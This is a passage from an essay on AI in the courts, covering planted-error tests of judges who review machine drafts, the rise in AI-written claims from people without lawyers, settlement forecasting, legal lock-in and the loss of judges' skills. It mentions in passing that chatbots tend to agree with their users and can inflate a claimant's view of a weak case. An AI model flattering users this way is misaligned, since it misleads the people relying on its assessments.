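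The most direct test is to plant errors. A court could include one draft with a known mistake in every 50, withhold it from the parties, and count how many of these mistakes the judges catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that are not in the bags. A judge who reviewed 1,000 drafts would see 20 planted errors. If the judge caught ten, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, which is too imprecise for grading one judge. Combining the results of ten judges would give a useful figure for the court.

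Planted errors might also keep judges alert. If a machine is wrong 0.3 percent of the time, a judge would see a real mistake about once in 330 drafts. With a planted error in one of every 50 drafts, she would see a mistake about once in 43. Judges could reasonably object to their own court tricking them, and the scheme takes time, because somebody has to write convincing mistakes and make sure none reaches a litigant.

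Even a judge who caught every planted error would miss some faults. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 language models what would be reasonable in 25 situations, such as how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deporting them. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's, but they varied less and tended to favour the government and companies. The questions were short and came without a case file, so the slant may not carry over to full drafts. If it did, each draft could still fall within the range of what a sensible judge might write, so a reviewer would have no reason to change it. Someone could detect the slant only by comparing hundreds of rulings with those of judges who had worked without the machine, and a court can make that comparison only while it still has judges who work that way.

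## Will AI make human judging scarcer, and could it be rebuilt?

AI makes it cheaper to prepare and file a case. Some people who now settle because they cannot afford a full hearing might then be able to have one. But people could also file more cases than judges have time for, which would make a human decision harder to get even if people wanted one as much as ever.

### The tsunami argument

In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech given in Oxford in May, Lord Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warned of a coming "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims from people without lawyers. A free chatbot can turn a rambling account of a grievance into a statement of claim that is worse than a lawyer's but good enough to start a case. The chatbot produces it in seconds, while court staff and judges need far longer just to read it.

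Briggs considers how the courts might cope. A decade ago, the civil courts of England and Wales made a surplus of about 100 million pounds a year, which could have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped it out. He doubts that taxpayers will fund more civil judges while the criminal courts have such a backlog. He rules out raising fees to hold claims down, citing the *UNISON* ruling against tribunal fees. Using AI for summaries, research and proofreading would help judges work faster, but not nearly fast enough. He concludes that the courts will have to automate much more of their response, and that someone must then decide whether machines should judge some of the cases.

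Briggs calls this a "democratic question" for the public to answer, because the public pays for judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if someone risked losing their liberty, home or access to their children, or faced financial ruin. He admits that the line is hard to define and may move.

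The line between small and serious claims is especially hard to draw for debts. English law lets a creditor owed 5,000 pounds or more ask a court to make the debtor bankrupt, so even a seemingly small claim for 6,000 pounds could lead to bankruptcy. A court sorting claims on the day they arrive could not tell which ones would end that way.

Other senior judges share Briggs's expectation. Vos said at the Old Bailey in February that people with a grievance now turn first to ChatGPT or Copilot, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's president, has spoken of a "huge increase" in claims and said courts may need to "fight fire with fire", as LBC's *AI is 'entering the courtroom to stay'* reports.

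### More people without lawyers

The best figures come from the American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, counted 22,234 such cases in 89 federal districts in 2022 and 41,377 in 2025.

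The total number of cases in the same districts rose much less, at least over a longer period. It was 29 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, but only about 4 percent higher than in 2019, because the number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer had fallen in the meantime. So far, the federal courts have a very different mix of cases but not many more than before the pandemic.

A model in Zhang and colleagues' paper helps explain how self-representation can grow faster than litigation. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer costs 6,000 dollars and wins 60 percent of the time, while a person acting alone wins 30 percent of the time and spends effort worth 1,500 dollars on the paperwork. Acting alone is the best choice for claims worth between 5,000 and 15,000 dollars. Smaller claims are not worth bringing, and larger ones justify hiring a lawyer.

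If AI cuts the effort of suing without a lawyer to the equivalent of 300 dollars, the range of claims worth bringing that way widens to between 1,000 and 19,000 dollars. Claims between 1,000 and 5,000 dollars are new lawsuits. Claims between 15,000 and 19,000 dollars would have reached court anyway, but with a lawyer.

Even a case that would have been filed anyway can take more of a court's time when the plaintiff has no lawyer, because the judge has to screen the complaint and read it charitably. Shah and Levy measured the total work from self-represented cases by counting docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing. By the spring of 2025, such cases produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Part of that increase reflects the larger number of cases, and the cases were not ending any sooner.

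### How much of the rise AI caused

Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare ordinary litigants with and without access. Zhang and colleagues instead used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as the comparison group. Relative to those petitions, self-representation in other cases rose by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The 2025 figure falls to 5.7 when they allow for an earlier upward trend. The comparison accounts for anything that affected both groups, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not for pressures that fall mainly on people outside prison. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, though their court figures are public.

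A critic of Shah and Levy points to such pressures in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. Filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and household debt was rising. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. The largest jump came in 2025, when the federal government was dropping consumer-protection cases and losing most of its civil rights lawyers, which left people to bring their own suits.

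The debt explanation does not fit the figures very well. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted only plaintiffs, the people who start cases, which leaves out defendants in debt cases, and still found nearly the same increase, from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT to 16.9 percent after. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from the filing fee also fell, from 42 to 36 percent, though hardship should have pushed it up. The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to dismiss, because it would produce new plaintiffs at the same time as the increase.

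Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 written before ChatGPT, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The Georgetown critic objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for the detector did not include legal writing. The single false alarm among the 800 older complaints partly answers this objection, because it suggests the detector rarely flags human legal writing, but it doesn't show how much AI writing the detector missed.

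Cohen-Sasson used a different method, which scores a complaint on how even its sentence lengths are, how varied its vocabulary is and how many words typical of AI it contains. Among freely written complaints in two large categories, mainly civil rights, 13.9 percent more scored highly than expected from the older complaints.

The average number of self-represented filings per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, so the increase makes up 35 percent of the later figure. Complaints with visible signs of AI would explain less than half of that increase, even if nobody would otherwise have filed them and the pattern held in every category. Some people surely asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves, which no detector would catch. AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but no one has measured how much.

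### Where the extra claims end up

Most of these plaintiffs do not get a trial. Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61 percent of those with complaints that Cohen-Sasson had flagged, compared with 54 percent of the others, even though the flagged complaints contained more legal citations and looked more professional. AI may be better at making a complaint look professional than at supplying the specific facts a federal complaint needs, or easier drafting may lead people to file weaker claims. Many recent cases are still open, so the gap could change as they finish.

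Nearly half of the flagged cases ended before the two sides had finished setting out their positions. Judges usually decide such cases from the written filings, without a hearing. If this continues, AI-written claims will take up judges' time and add to the kind of rulings without trial that Hadfield counted, but lead to few hearings.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small-claims courts, which handle disputes much like the one over Briggs's kettle. These courts don't allow lawyers to appear, and a claim takes a one-page form, so drafting was never much of an obstacle. Short forms also limit how much chatbot-written text a judge has to read. In 2016 Briggs recommended an online court that would help people without lawyers put simple claims into a standard format. A court could offer that help before it considered letting a machine decide anything.

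Britain's employment tribunals look more like the courts in Briggs's forecast. In the year to March 2026, new claims by single workers rose by 39 percent and open ones by 55 percent, according to Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics*. However, group claims fell by 40 percent. The tribunals also finished 12 percent fewer single claims than the year before, which would have lengthened the queue even without AI.

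According to Mondaq's *Employment tribunal claims are rising rapidly*, minutes from a tribunal users' meeting in October 2025 attribute the workload partly to unrepresented people who use AI to write overly complex claims and partly to a growing number of whistleblowing and discrimination cases. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that long submissions, often written with AI, make hearings longer. These impressions from people who work in the tribunals are plausible, but they do not show how much of the workload is due to AI.

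A rise of that size matters even if AI caused only some of it. Suppose a tribunal can finish 1,000 claims a year and starts receiving 1,390. After three years, 1,170 claims will be waiting, and someone who files a new one will wait about 14 months. Litigants who preferred a human judge would face this delay rather than the fee in the fee model, and some might accept a machine's ruling instead.

### Better forecasts and cheaper trials

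Even with enough judges, AI could reduce trials by making their results easier to predict. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of disputes. Two sides who agree about what a court would do have good reason to settle, because settling saves both the cost of a trial. A dispute goes to trial when the claimant expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose, and the difference is larger than the saving. This happens mostly in close cases, where both sides can believe they will win.

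Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than settling. The claimant sees a 70 percent chance of winning, but the defendant thinks the claimant's chance is 30 percent. The claimant expects to net $55,000 from a trial ($70,000 minus costs) and will not settle for less. The defendant expects a trial to cost $45,000 ($30,000 plus costs) and will not pay more to settle, so they go to trial.

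Now suppose both sides use good prediction software, and their forecasts move to 55 and 45 percent. The claimant will accept anything above 40,000 dollars and the defendant will pay up to 60,000, so they can settle. In general, a trial happens when

(claimant's forecast − defendant's forecast) × amount at stake > combined cost of a trial.

Here the forecasts have to differ by more than 30 percentage points.

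But AI could also make trials cheaper. If it cut each side's cost from 15,000 dollars to 4,000, a difference of eight points between their forecasts would be enough to send the case to trial. With forecasts of 55 and 45 percent, the claimant would want at least 51,000 dollars to settle and the defendant would offer at most 49,000, so they would go to trial. In this model, the number of trials does not change if AI shrinks disagreements and trial costs by the same proportion, so the outcome depends on which falls faster.

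There is little sign yet that complex litigation is getting cheaper. According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest American law firms earned 13 percent more in 2025 while billing almost the same number of hours. They suggest that cheaper firms may be taking the routine work, leaving the top firms with clients who care less about price. They also cite a test from October 2026 in which the best AI system fully completed only about a quarter of the demanding legal tasks. AI has improved quickly, so that result may soon be out of date, but a trial with many witnesses is still expensive.

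The two sides' forecasts may not converge either. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator predicts a result from one side's documents, so two opponents could each run it and get different answers. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which Cohen-Sasson suggests could make people overconfident about weak claims. A claimant is harder to settle with if a chatbot raises her estimate of her chances from 70 to 85 percent. Forecasts are most likely to converge when both sides are companies whose lawyers have exchanged evidence and use similar software, and least likely to when one side has only a chatbot.

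### When the law stops changing

If forecasts converge, courts will first lose the close cases, which are the ones that develop the law. Two programs trained on the same old rulings will predict that a court would follow those rulings. The parties will settle at the predicted figure, and no judge will get the chance to say that the old rulings no longer make sense. The next version of the software will have no new ruling to train on, and nobody will know whether its predictions were right.

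Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes a similar danger in courts where humans and AI share the judging. The AI might work as a judge's clerk, or it might decide small cases that people could appeal to a human. She argues that in both arrangements, turning rules and procedures into algorithms makes them harder to change. The common law already changes slowly because judges follow earlier decisions, and algorithms would slow it further. She calls this technological-legal lock-in and fears that it would cause the law to stagnate and courts to lose legitimacy.

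Suppose courts have always let landlords keep the deposit of a tenant who leaves without written notice. A judge hears from a tenant who gave notice by text message, decides that a text counts as writing, and explains why. Other judges agree, and within a few years the rule has changed. A program trained on the older cases would instead draft a ruling for the landlord each time, and a judge in a hurry would sign it.

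Software can also be easier to change than a profession's habits. A court that accepted the first judge's reasoning could update its program in an afternoon, and every later draft would follow the new rule. A judge can also ask a modern language model for arguments on the tenant's side, which the systems available when Crootof wrote could not produce. It is harder to notice that the rule needs changing. Judges notice this by hearing cases in which the rule produces a bad result, and a judge who only approves drafts would hear fewer of them. Crootof thought that courts had limited time to choose better designs before the first ones became established.

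### Bringing judges back

A legislature that wants to restore a shrunken role in the courts can do so. Spain brought back the jury by statute in 1995, decades after the Civil War had ended it. Japan suspended its jury system in 1943, but since 2009 citizens there have decided serious criminal cases alongside judges.

Jurors need no training, so a country with judges and courtrooms can restore juries by sending out summonses. Judges and trial lawyers learn their work over many years, largely by doing it, and the decline of trials has given them far fewer chances to learn. In 1990 the federal courts held 9,263 civil trials and had 575 district judgeships, about 16 trials for each. In 2025 they held 1,681 and had 677 judgeships, about two and a half for each. Magistrate judges and retired judges who still hear cases conducted some of those trials, so the real averages were lower in both years.

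These figures measure practice, not skill, and a judge who holds three trials a year may still run them well. But lawyers have long worried about the lost experience. In 2010 Tracy McCormack and Christopher Bodnar argued in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* that lawyers should have to tell clients when they lack jury trial experience. A lawyer who has never tried a case also has a personal reason to recommend settling, so a fall in trials can cause a further fall.

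AI could remove other kinds of practice. Lord Sales, another UK Supreme Court justice, warned a conference that junior lawyers develop judgment through the routine work that firms are handing to AI, according to Legal Cheek's *The hidden cost of AI efficiency*. A trainee who reads 50 cases gradually learns which ones matter. The long-term danger with AI, he said, is that people "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong." He suggested that some lawyers may have to train without AI, and that firms may need to spend more on training fewer people.

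Sales was talking about lawyers, but England chooses its judges mainly from experienced lawyers, so a gap in training today would affect the courts in 15 or 20 years. Briggs raised the same concern about people who are already judges. He asked how they would develop their skills, or even keep them, if their usual job became reviewing a machine's draft.

The clearest measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies, at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, that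 share fell by about a fifth, to 22.4 percent.

The study was observational. The clinics were busier in the second period, and the patients whom doctors then examined without AI may have differed from those in the first. The researchers also did not test whether the skill came back with practice, which a court hoping to rebuild human judging would most need to know.

An experiment with programmers is closer to Sales's concern about trainees. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

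Spotting a growth on a screen and learning a software library are narrower tasks than judging, so these numbers cannot predict how much skill a judge would lose. But they make it reasonable to expect some loss, and within months in some tasks.

If a court had its judges decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer, in order to measure the AI's influence on them, the same cases could keep the judges in practice. The judges would have to do the research and writing in those cases themselves. If the sample was one case in ten, the court would give up about a tenth of the time that AI saves, and it would be under pressure to use AI in those cases too in a year when its backlog was growing.
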